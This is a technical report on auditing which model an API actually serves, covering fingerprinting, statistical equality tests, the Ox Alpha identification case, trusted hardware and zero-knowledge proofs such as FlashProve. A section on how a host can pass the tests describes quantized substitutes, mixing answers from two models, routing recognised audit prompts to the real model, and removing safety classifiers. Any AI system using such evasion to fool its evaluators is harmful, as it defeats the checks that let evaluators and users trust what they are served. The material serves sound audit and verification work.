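Correct answers don't reveal much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four models and their compressed copies about their identity, 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer. When asked for their size or precision, they were right less than 5% of the time. A host can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. When the researchers told models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models named their real developers much less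 often, although some contradicted the instruction.

### Eight questions and a library of known models

LLMmap, the tool that the auditors of shadow APIs used, asks cleverer questions. Its purpose is security testing, since an attacker who knows which model an application runs can prepare attacks for that model. A good question has two properties. Different versions answer it differently, and any one version answers it in much the same way whatever its system prompt and settings. If d is a distance between answers, and M_v(q) is version v's answer to question q, then a good q makes

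E[d(M_v(q), M_w(q))] large for different versions v and w, and

E[d(s(M_v(q)), t(M_v(q)))] small for different setups s and t of the same version.

Questions about a model's own training can work well for identifying it even if the answers are made up, because each version tends to make up a different answer.

LLMmap sends a model eight questions, and a neural network trained on known models uses the answers to pick one of 42 versions. Pasquini and colleagues report that it is right more than 95% of the time, including when the application adds a hidden system prompt or retrieval. This version of the tool always picks one of the 42, even if the tested model is not among them. A second version computes a signature for each model, so users can add new models to the library. Its nearest match may still be wrong, as it probably was for two "GPT-5" endpoints in the audit of shadow APIs.

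LLMmap also does worse on modified models. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of 22 derivatives. Closely related models are hard to tell apart too. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) sent the eight questions to the recent models GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash and found nothing in the style or format of the answers that distinguished them.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

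If a host names its model, an auditor can test that one claim instead of searching a library. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: given two sets of samples, decide whether they came from the same distribution. Their test works like this:

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
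2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from the API and ten from the reference, with the same settings. Each continuation has up to 50 tokens.
3. Compare continuations of the same prompt in pairs. The similarity of two continuations y and y′ is the number of positions at which they have the same token: k(y, y′) = Σ 1(yᵢ = y′ᵢ). This is the string kernel.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where p and p′ are answers from the reference, and q and q′ are answers from the API:

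   MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

5. Pool all the answers, deal them at random into two new groups and compute the MMD again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the distributions differ.

Suppose two answers from the reference model agree at 6 positions on average, two answers from the API agree at 7, and an answer from each agree at 5. The MMD is 6 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 3. If the API ran the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how far from zero the MMD can get by chance.

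With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change, such as compression or a watermark, 77.4% of the time (the median). Real audits are harder because many APIs return plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. This table shows how often the test then detected a change when the reference was Llama-3.1 8B:

| What actually answered | Detected |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
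| Llama-3 8B, the previous generation | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, a larger sibling | 75% |
| Llama-3.1 8B in 4-bit form | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B in 8-bit form | 7% |

The test is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so a rate of 7% means it hardly detected the 8-bit copy.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Even so, they flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

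Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity may have been running the same model at a lower temperature than the researchers had requested, which would explain why its answers to the same prompt were unusually alike.

The endpoints that passed may not have been exact copies either. All four of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. The test is weak at detecting 8-bit copies, which is enough to explain this result. (Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

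### Ranking one answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing sends every prompt about ten times, which a host could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once. It uses 100 ordinary questions that people have asked ChatGPT. For each question, the auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from a reference copy of the model on their own computer.

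The auditor then uses the reference copy to score every answer. For each token in the answer, the score looks up its place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and takes the average of the logarithms of these places. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and more surprising answers score higher. For prompt i, the rank of the API's answer is

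rᵢ = (L + U × E) / 100,

where L is the number of reference answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the API runs the reference model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution, so its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

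ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. A large value means that the ranks bunch together somewhere, so the API's answers are too predictable or too surprising for the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, giving each 100 API calls. They supposed that the host sends only some requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over every share from none to all:

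| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 89.2–89.5% | 76.6–80.2% |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance. The rank-based test was clearly better at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts, which matter most for safety, but neither test was much good at detecting 8-bit copies.

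The rank-based test also avoided a false alarm that the MMD test raised on Hugging Face's service, where it flagged Mistral-7B every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B only 21% of the time.

The rank-based test needs the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

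### Checking for changes over time

The MMD test doesn't need the weights, so it works for closed models. The auditor can use answers collected earlier from the same API as the reference. For example, an evaluator can save ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day of a safety test, then collect new ones a month later and compare the two sets. This costs very little, but it only works if the evaluator saved answers at the time of the safety test.

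More frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an evaluator who tests an unchanged service every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that chance to 11% but makes the test less likely to detect a real change. Collecting the first set of answers over several days would also help, so that it covers any configurations the provider runs side by side.

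Comparing token counts takes even less work. Most APIs report how many tokens the prompt contained, and models with different tokenizers split the same text differently. Xi simulated a service that secretly switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini. The counts for five prompts matched the saved ones before the switch and differed by −7 to +23 tokens afterwards. However, a new version usually has the same tokenizer as the old one, so this method will miss most ordinary updates.

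### How a host can pass the tests

So far the host has made no effort to hide anything. Cai and colleagues asked what happens if it does. In their first attack, the host simply replaces the model with a quantized copy, which saves money and changes the answers very little. Most of the tests they tried could not tell the two apart:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each version's writing | 48.7–51.7% correct, the same as guessing |
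| Asking the model its name | Same family name from both |
| MMD test, smaller model | Detected less than 20% of the time |
| Benchmark (MMLU, Llama-3-70B) | 78.2% for the original, 77.8% for the copy |

The same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at distinguishing unrelated models. The researchers also tried setting the temperature to 0 and checking for identical text. Across 100 questions, the API services' output never exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copy, so this test would fail every host.

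In the second attack, the host mixes answers from two models. Suppose it sends a share s of requests to the substitute. The MMD is a squared distance between averages, and mixing moves the API's average only a fraction s of the way towards the substitute's. The distance the auditor can measure is therefore

MMD(reference, mixture) = s² × MMD(reference, substitute).

If the substitute handles a fifth of the requests, only 4% of the signal is left. At that share, the MMD test did no better than chance in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

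An auditor can compensate by collecting about 25 times as many answers, or 6,250 instead of 250, because the random error in the MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers. That would cost at most a few dollars at the prices Gao and colleagues paid in 2024. The host also saves much less money if it has to run the real model for four requests out of five.

The third attack is harder to counter. The host looks for signs of an audit, such as well-known benchmark questions, and sends those requests to the real model while ordinary customers get the substitute. Collecting more answers does not help, because they all come from the real model. The best defence is to use prompts that look like normal traffic, as the rank-based test does. But Zhu and colleagues did not try their test on a host that knew how it worked.

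Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose. These give an auditor far more information than the text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the auditor needs the model's weights to calculate the correct values, and has to decide how large a difference is suspicious, because the values vary a little with the chips and the serving software. Hosts also decide whether to return log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none. A host that recognises an audit could return the real model's text and log probabilities. Cai and colleagues think trusted hardware is more promising, but hosts would have to agree to use it.

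### Honest hosts and AgentProv

Tests can also wrongly flag a host that runs the model it advertises. If the host adds its own system prompt, the wording of the answers changes even though the weights are the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes.

For example, AgentProv asks the model to schedule a team meeting and offers four tools called create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. Their descriptions are identical, so any of them would do, but models have consistent preferences. The auditor uses 20 such tasks, sends each one 50 times with the tools in random order, and counts the choices. If fₖₐ is the share of all 1,000 requests in which the reference got task k and chose option a, and gₖₐ is the same share for the API, the test statistic is

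T = Σ (fₖₐ − gₖₐ)².

The options include calling no tool and making a malformed call. As in the MMD test, the auditor shuffles the results to see how large T can get by chance.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on 36 open-weight models. It distinguished all 630 possible pairs, and so did the two text tests. They then gave five models three different system prompts without touching the weights, so every alarm was false:

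| Test | False alarms (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 |
| LLMmap, adapted for this purpose | 3 |
| Rank-based test | 8 |
| MMD test | 10 |

One of the three system prompts was a single space, and even that set off the MMD test for three of the five models.

These rates are rough because they come from only five models. AgentProv did worse in a further experiment, where instructions of the kind that software agents use caused false alarms for two of six models. AgentProv can also miss compression. It flagged a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B but accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests flagged.

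Wang and colleagues attribute the preferences to the tool names that models saw in training. But AgentProv worked just as well when they replaced the names with random strings, so part of the signal may come from something else, such as how often each model calls no tool at all.

The researchers also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows what these endpoints were running, so the researchers looked for hidden system prompts by comparing the number of prompt tokens each host reported with their own count. Five endpoints had extra tokens, which could explain why the text tests flagged them. But three of the five had only one extra token, which is too short for an instruction and may be just a formatting marker.

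An alarm caused by a system prompt is false if the auditor wants to know whether the host is running the right weights, and AgentProv is the better choice for that. But a safety evaluator usually cares about the whole served system, including the system prompt. For that purpose, the MMD test's alarm was correct, and AgentProv would have missed a change that could matter.

AgentProv could still tell GPT-4o mini from GPT-4o when mini was told to imitate GPT-4o and given examples of its choices. A small Qwen model trained to copy a larger one's choices passed on the tasks it had trained on but failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some tasks secret. Mixing answers from the real model and a substitute did fool the test once the real model handled about half of the requests.

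### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, the model Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, free and without a developer's name. An equality test had no claim to check, so people had to work out which model it was. Li reported in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that by the next day the researcher Ben Davis was "99%" sure it belonged to the GLM family of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai.

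Xi reached a similar conclusion on 23 August by a more formal method. Xi first compared Ox Alpha's listing with the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Forty-eight had the same maximum input length, and six of those also had the same maximum output length. Three of the six had matching reasoning settings, namely Ox Alpha itself and two entries for GLM-5.3. Xi reports that a final filter, on whether a model accepts images and video, left one match. But GLM-5.3 did not list video, so that match was probably Ox Alpha's own entry.

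The second step used token counts. If two services have the same tokenizer, and each adds a fixed hidden prompt of its own, then for every text u

count_A(u) − count_B(u) = Δ,

where Δ is the difference in length between the two hidden prompts. With different tokenizers, the difference changes from text to text. Xi sent the same 20 prompts, short and long, in Chinese and English, to Ox Alpha and several candidates:

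| Candidate | Difference on short prompts | Difference on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

Someone who had tried only the short prompts could easily have concluded that Ox Alpha was related to step-3.7-flash. The full set of prompts left only the GLM models as candidates. It could not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, so Xi relied on the catalogue to tell them apart.

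Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to reveal its identity and never got a credible answer. After the model's identity became public, its responses readily identified it as Z.ai's GLM, so the operator had presumably suppressed the answer while the model was anonymous.

On 26 August Z.ai released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026). The next day Xi repeated four of the prompts on the public version, and the difference was still exactly 75 tokens.

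Xi had therefore identified the right family and version number. The version number reveals less about the weights than it seems to. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the new model has 320 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2, and a substantially different architecture. Yet both models have the same tokenizer. An evaluator who had applied GLM-5.2's safety results to Ox Alpha because the token counts matched would have been relying on tests of a very different model.

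Xi did not predict the "Flash" variant and acknowledges that token counts can't identify a checkpoint or reveal quantization. The release doesn't establish which checkpoint answered during the anonymous week either. In the Hugging Face forum thread *chat template update*, Z.ai asked people who had already downloaded the model to fetch a corrected chat template. One user also reported stray line breaks in the online service's output that had not appeared with Ox Alpha. A template or a software bug could have caused them even if the weights were the same, but outsiders can't check.

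This is also only one case. Xi saved dated measurements on 23 August but did not publish a prediction, and Davis had already named the family. A dishonest host could have defeated the method. In a separate experiment, Xi set up a service that ran a Kimi model but reported GLM-5.3's token counts, and it passed the token test. The substitution was detectable because the model's answers identified it as Kimi, which a host could probably have prevented with a system prompt.

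### What a match or a mismatch justifies

A match means only that the test found no difference, so it is strong evidence only against substitutes the test usually detects. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a host is secretly serving an 8-bit copy of the model. If the host passes the MMD test, which detects such copies 7% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.8%. The same result almost rules out a model from another developer, since the test detected every such swap in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who reports a match should say which substitutes the test can detect, and how often.

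A mismatch, as in the audit of shadow APIs, does not reveal its cause. Suppose that one host in 20 has substituted another model, that every host adds a system prompt, and that the test catches every substitution. With the MMD test's false-alarm rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment, only about 7% of the flagged hosts would have substituted a model. With AgentProv's rate, about 44% would have. A mismatch therefore justifies questioning the host and looking for hidden prompts, but not accusing anyone of fraud. Even without knowing the cause, a safety evaluator can stop applying the old results to that service until someone has repeated the tests.

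Neither result is strong evidence about kinds of prompt the auditor did not send. If a provider removes a safety classifier, the service's continuations of Wikipedia articles will probably stay the same, and it will pass. An evaluator who wants to know whether an old refusal rate still holds should include some of the original harmful requests in the comparison.

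## Proving which model produced an answer

A host that recognises an audit can pass any test based on its answers, so stronger evidence needs the host's cooperation. The host can run the model on chips that report what they have loaded, let a checker repeat some of its calculations, or supply a mathematical proof with each answer. These methods require the customer to trust different people and equipment, and they provide evidence about different parts of the served system.

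### Trusted hardware

Some processors and AI chips can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. Such a chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded. A customer could use one like this:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
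2. When the machine starts, it hashes the firmware, the operating system and the serving program as it loads them. The serving program then hashes the weights.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hashes and a public key for an encrypted connection.
4. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those in an evaluation report. The random number shows that the chip has only just signed the report.
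5. The customer sends the question over the encrypted connection, which only the program in the report can read.

The customer has to trust both the chip's maker and whoever inspected the program. A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what it does, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with that hash. A program that fetches its system prompt from another server after starting could change its behaviour without changing any hash.

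Attestation appeals to safety evaluators mainly because it can cover more than the weights. If the operator puts the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the router inside the protected program, the report can include their hashes too, and removing a classifier would then change the report.

Cai and colleagues say that trusted hardware reduces performance less than zero-knowledge proofs do, but depends heavily on specific infrastructure. That dependence is a bigger problem for very large models, which don't fit on one chip. The customer needs a report from every chip that holds part of the model, and the chips have to protect the data they send each other. An operator with thousands of older machines would also have to replace or upgrade them.

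Physical attacks are a more basic weakness. Trusted hardware is usually sold to people who want to protect their data from a cloud company, but here the company that owns the machines is under suspicion. It can spend as long as it likes with the chips, and if it extracts a signing key, it can sign a report for any software and weights it chooses. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel's protected environments using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was connected between the processor and its memory. Inspections of the data centre would help, though they add another party to trust.

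### Rerunning logged requests

Recomputation works on ordinary chips. The provider logs every request, including the full input, the answer and the settings. A checker who has the weights picks some entries, runs the model on them again and compares the results. The model can process the whole prompt and answer at once and score every token of the answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the tokens one by one.

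The customer has to trust the checker. For a closed model, the provider also has to trust the checker with the weights, which might mean letting the checker work on the provider's premises. The log also has to match what customers received. A provider could help by signing a receipt for each answer when it sends the answer, so that customers can later look for their requests in the log.

Exact repetition is hard because of the rounding differences between chips and programs described at the start. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes technical notes, describes a test by a Level1Techs forum user who ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single graphics card and changed only the software for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Repeated runs with the same software were identical to the last bit, but changing the software changed the model's top choice at some positions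 in a prompt of about 100,000 tokens. When the user let the model continue writing, one such change made it query the wrong port on a piece of network equipment.

This was one test on one machine, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen, but it suggests that a checker with the same chip and software could repeat a run exactly. Runs on a busy service are harder to repeat, because the server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. A checker could repeat them only if the log recorded the groups or the provider used slower software that always adds in the same order.

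Expert routing can make small differences much larger. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router inside the model (separate from the router that chooses between models) scores them for each token. If two experts score 2.0001 and 2.0000, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. Some serving software also limits how many tokens one expert handles at a time, so another customer's request can affect which expert a token reaches.

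A checker therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, which also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. Suppose an honest rerun disagrees with the log on 5 tokens in every 1,000, while an 8-bit copy of the model disagrees on 15. A single disagreement wouldn't show which model was used, but over 10,000 tokens the checker would expect about 50 disagreements from the real model and 150 from the copy. If the disagreements are independent, these counts would usually vary by only 10 or 20, so the checker could tell the two apart. Changes to a few words in one answer would be harder to catch, unless the model assigned the new words a very low probability.

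### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

To use a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like the salted hash described earlier. It then proves that the committed weights produced a particular answer. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, and the checker needs neither the weights nor special hardware to verify it.

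It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it, but checking is often much cheaper. Suppose a provider says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the provider did not know r when it chose C.

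Proof systems use random checks like this on numbers that the checker never sees. Those built from hash functions work roughly as follows:

1. The prover records the steps of the calculation as a long list of numbers, which have to satisfy certain equations if every step is correct.
2. It rewrites the list in a longer, redundant form, in which any two different lists disagree at a large share of positions. It then publishes the root of a hash tree over the result.
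3. A hash of what the prover has published so far determines which positions to check, so the prover can't choose convenient ones.
4. The prover reveals the numbers at those positions, with the hashes that link them to the root. The verifier checks that they satisfy the equations. Random numbers mixed into the list keep the revealed values from giving away anything about the weights.

If a false list would fail at half of all positions, k random checks would miss it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. So a few hundred checks can be enough for a calculation with billions of steps. The customer has to trust the mathematics and the verification program, but not the provider or its machines.

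The difficulty has been the time needed to make the proof. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) reports that earlier systems took about an hour to prove a calculation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or 15 minutes for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for a much larger model. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The main purpose, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve is a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

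Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which makes the proof easier. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Anthropic's technical report, explains that each expert layer runs one of 128 experts for each token, plus one expert that all tokens share. Only about 17 billion parameters are therefore active for any token. FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place and checks that the router chose the right expert. It hides which expert was chosen, but not the model's architecture.

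The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one such preparation covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, then a proof for each request. These are the main figures for a request of 1,024 tokens:

| Item | Result |
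|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100 chip, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory |
| Time for one proof by itself | About 58 seconds |
| Time for a batch of 24 | About 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

Larger batches add little more speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of about 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size that Anthropic's guide calls unreliable on chips with 80 GB of memory.

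The only earlier proof for Maverick came from VerInf, another open-source system. According to 孙, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a calculation over 1,000 tokens, and the 93.6 GB proof took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a much weaker chip than the H100, so its times aren't directly comparable with FlashProve's. Proof size doesn't depend on the chip, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

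### What one proof covers

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens in each request, including the prompt, not just those in the answer. In the main test, as 孙 explains, each proof checked only one token of output, the one right after the prompt. It showed that this token was the committed model's highest-scoring choice.

The developers also tested proofs that checked every token of a reply, and these took no measurable extra time. The speed was about 39 checked tokens a second. Proofs of whole replies are much more useful for identifying a model, because a proof of only the first token would still pass if someone had rewritten the rest.

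Checking that each token was the model's highest-scoring option works when the model runs at temperature 0. Most chatbots choose at random among several likely tokens, so their answers would often fail this check even if the provider were honest. A proof for these chatbots would also have to show that the provider made the random choice fairly, for example by using a random seed it could not pick itself.

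Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the prompt. A short question about medicines fits, but a long system prompt might use up the limit, and the first few steps of a programming task would. Attestable, a company that launched its own proof system in August 2026, states a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

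FlashProve also works with whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that AI chips normally use. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, which removes the problem that makes recomputation difficult. But the model has to be converted first. Anthropic's team took a 4-bit copy of Maverick that someone else had published and converted it again. The commitment therefore identifies this converted copy, not Meta's original weights. A safety test of the original might not apply to the copy, as Kaya's experiments with 4-bit copies showed.

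A provider would also have to serve the converted copy, or one that gives the same answers. If it served a faster 8-bit version and used the converted copy only for proofs, the two would sometimes produce different tokens, and the provider could not prove those answers. Attestable's system has a similar limitation because it also uses whole numbers for matrix multiplication.

### The cost of a proof

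Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per chip, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM. At the highest load tested, when vLLM was most efficient, the ratio was about 94.

According to 孙, the 72-fold figure compares proving with "prefill", the stage in which a model reads text it already has. Writing an answer one token at a time normally takes more GPU time per token than reading, so the ratio would probably be lower than 72 if proving were compared with a full request that included a long answer.

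A single proof costs less than one cent if an H100 costs $3 an hour. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds of H100 time per request. A hospital might pay a cent to prove which model gave important advice, but a company that answers a billion short questions a day could not afford to do so for all of them.

The customer can also read the answer before the proof is ready. The provider sends the answer immediately, and a separate machine later repeats the calculation to make the proof. However, an answer altered by an attacker can do harm before anyone checks it.

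### Can customers trust the verifier?

A mistake in the verification program could make it accept false proofs, so Anthropic released two verifiers: a fast one in C++ for everyday use, and a slower one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Claude helped build the system, and that the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

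The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that FlashProve has three descriptions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code), and Anthropic does not promise that they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they mean what the paper says.

Nobody has formally checked the program that makes the proofs. This is a bigger risk for the provider than for customers. A correct verifier rejects a false proof however the prover made it, but a faulty prover could produce proofs that leak information about the model's weights.

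### NANOZK's layer-by-layer proofs

Wang's NANOZK divides the work differently. A language model passes its data through a series of layers, each of which needs only the output of the layer before. NANOZK makes a separate proof for each layer ℓ that

h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁; W_ℓ),

where h_ℓ₋₁ is the layer's input, h_ℓ its output, W_ℓ its weights and f_ℓ its calculation. Each proof includes a hash of the input and a hash of the output. The verifier checks that the output hash of one layer equals the input hash of the next, which stops a provider from combining valid proofs from different calculations. To identify a model, the verifier also needs to know that each W_ℓ is the one the provider committed to, or the provider could prove a correct calculation with the wrong weights.

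Different machines can prove different layers at the same time, and the proofs are tiny. Wang tested the method on networks the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using one ordinary processor:

| | One layer | All 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove, including setup | 43 seconds | 8.6 minutes |
| The same, with 12 parallel workers | | 3.2 minutes |
| Size of the proof | 6.9 KB | 83 KB |

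The 43 seconds and 6.9 KB that the paper's summary gives for "GPT-2 scale transformers" do not cover the whole model. Most of the 43 seconds is setup, which the provider does only once. After that, each layer takes about six seconds to prove, and the verifier can check it in 23 milliseconds.

NANOZK's proofs are much smaller than FlashProve's and quicker to check, but Maverick has over 3,000 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model. Wang expects the method to extend to larger models because proving time hardly changed as the layers grew from 64 to 768 units wide. Layers in current large models are many times wider than that, so the method still needs to be tested on them.

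Like FlashProve, NANOZK has to replace some ordinary operations. It looks up the values of functions such as exponentials in tables instead of calculating them. This left the perplexity of three small models unchanged to two decimal places, which is encouraging, but as with quantization, it is weak evidence about whether refusals changed.

Wang also suggests saving money by proving only the layers that most affect the output. Proving half the layers, chosen this way, covered 62% to 86% of the models' measured sensitivity. Wang warns that this does not guarantee security, because a dishonest provider could alter the other layers. Evaluators have another reason for caution, because the layers that matter most for predicting ordinary text may not be the ones that matter most for refusing harmful requests.

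### Checking an answer against an audit

Suppose that Example AI, the invented developer from the bill of materials, adopts a system like FlashProve for Model M. An institute audits the model in October, and a pharmacist uses it in December:

1. Example AI publishes a commitment, c, to Model M's weights.
2. The institute sends 500 harmful requests and asks for a proof of every answer. It checks the proofs against c and prints c in its report, next to the refusal rate.
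3. In December the pharmacist asks whether two drugs are safe together. The answer arrives at once and the proof a few minutes later.
4. The pharmacist's software takes c from the institute's report and gives the verifier c, the input, the answer and the proof.
5. If the verifier accepts, the weights that the institute tested produce that answer to that input.

The proofs in the second step are necessary because without them Example AI could commit to one set of weights and let the institute test another. At FlashProve's speed for Maverick, one H100 would take about 78 minutes to produce 500 proofs, which would take up about 9.4 GB. The pharmacist's software also has to get the commitment c from the institute, because Example AI could otherwise supply a new commitment along with a new model.

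If the verifier rejects the proof, the pharmacist can't tell why. Example AI might have released a better version, converted the same weights differently or made a mistake, or an attacker might have changed the answer.

A proof would give the pharmacist evidence about one particular answer, which none of the black-box tests can provide. It would also help where a service uses several models under one name. If Example AI published a commitment for each model, the proof would show whether the main model or a fallback had answered.

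### Changes that leave the proof valid

A proof of this kind covers the calculation from input to output, but a served system also has parts outside that calculation. If Example AI removes a safety classifier after the audit, customers may get many more harmful answers, but every proof remains valid because the weights have not changed.

When a classifier blocks a request, the customer gets a standard refusal that the model did not write, so there is no calculation by the model to prove. An evaluator would have to count those refusals separately and take Example AI's word that the classifier produced them.

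A proof can cover a system prompt because the prompt is part of the model's input. But FlashProve's verifier needs to see the input, so Example AI would have to show customers its hidden prompt. Alternatively, developers could extend the method so that a proof uses a hash of the prompt, and the institute could record that hash during the audit. If the December proof used a different hash, the pharmacist would know that the prompt had changed. The same approach could cover documents that the service retrieves, but it would not show why the service picked them.

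The methods differ in which later changes they can reveal:

| Change after the audit | Trusted hardware | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Yes, if the answers differ enough | Yes |
| New system prompt | If the report includes its hash | If the log has the full input | If the verifier sees the prompt or its hash |
| Classifier removed | If the report includes its hash | Only if the checker also reruns the classifier | No, unless the provider also proves the classifier's calculation |
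| Some requests sent to another model | Only for customers who ask for a report | Only if the log includes them | Only for answers with a proof |

Using trusted hardware for the whole service and occasional proofs for the weights might therefore work better than either method alone. An operator who forged an attestation still could not produce valid proofs for answers from the wrong weights, and the attestation would cover the classifiers that the proofs leave out.

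The problem in the last row of the table also affects a wider use that Anthropic suggests. Some proposals would require companies to use their chips for serving models instead of training stronger ones. A company could prove how much serving it had done, but 孙 points out that this would not rule out training at the same time.

### Proving a sample or every answer

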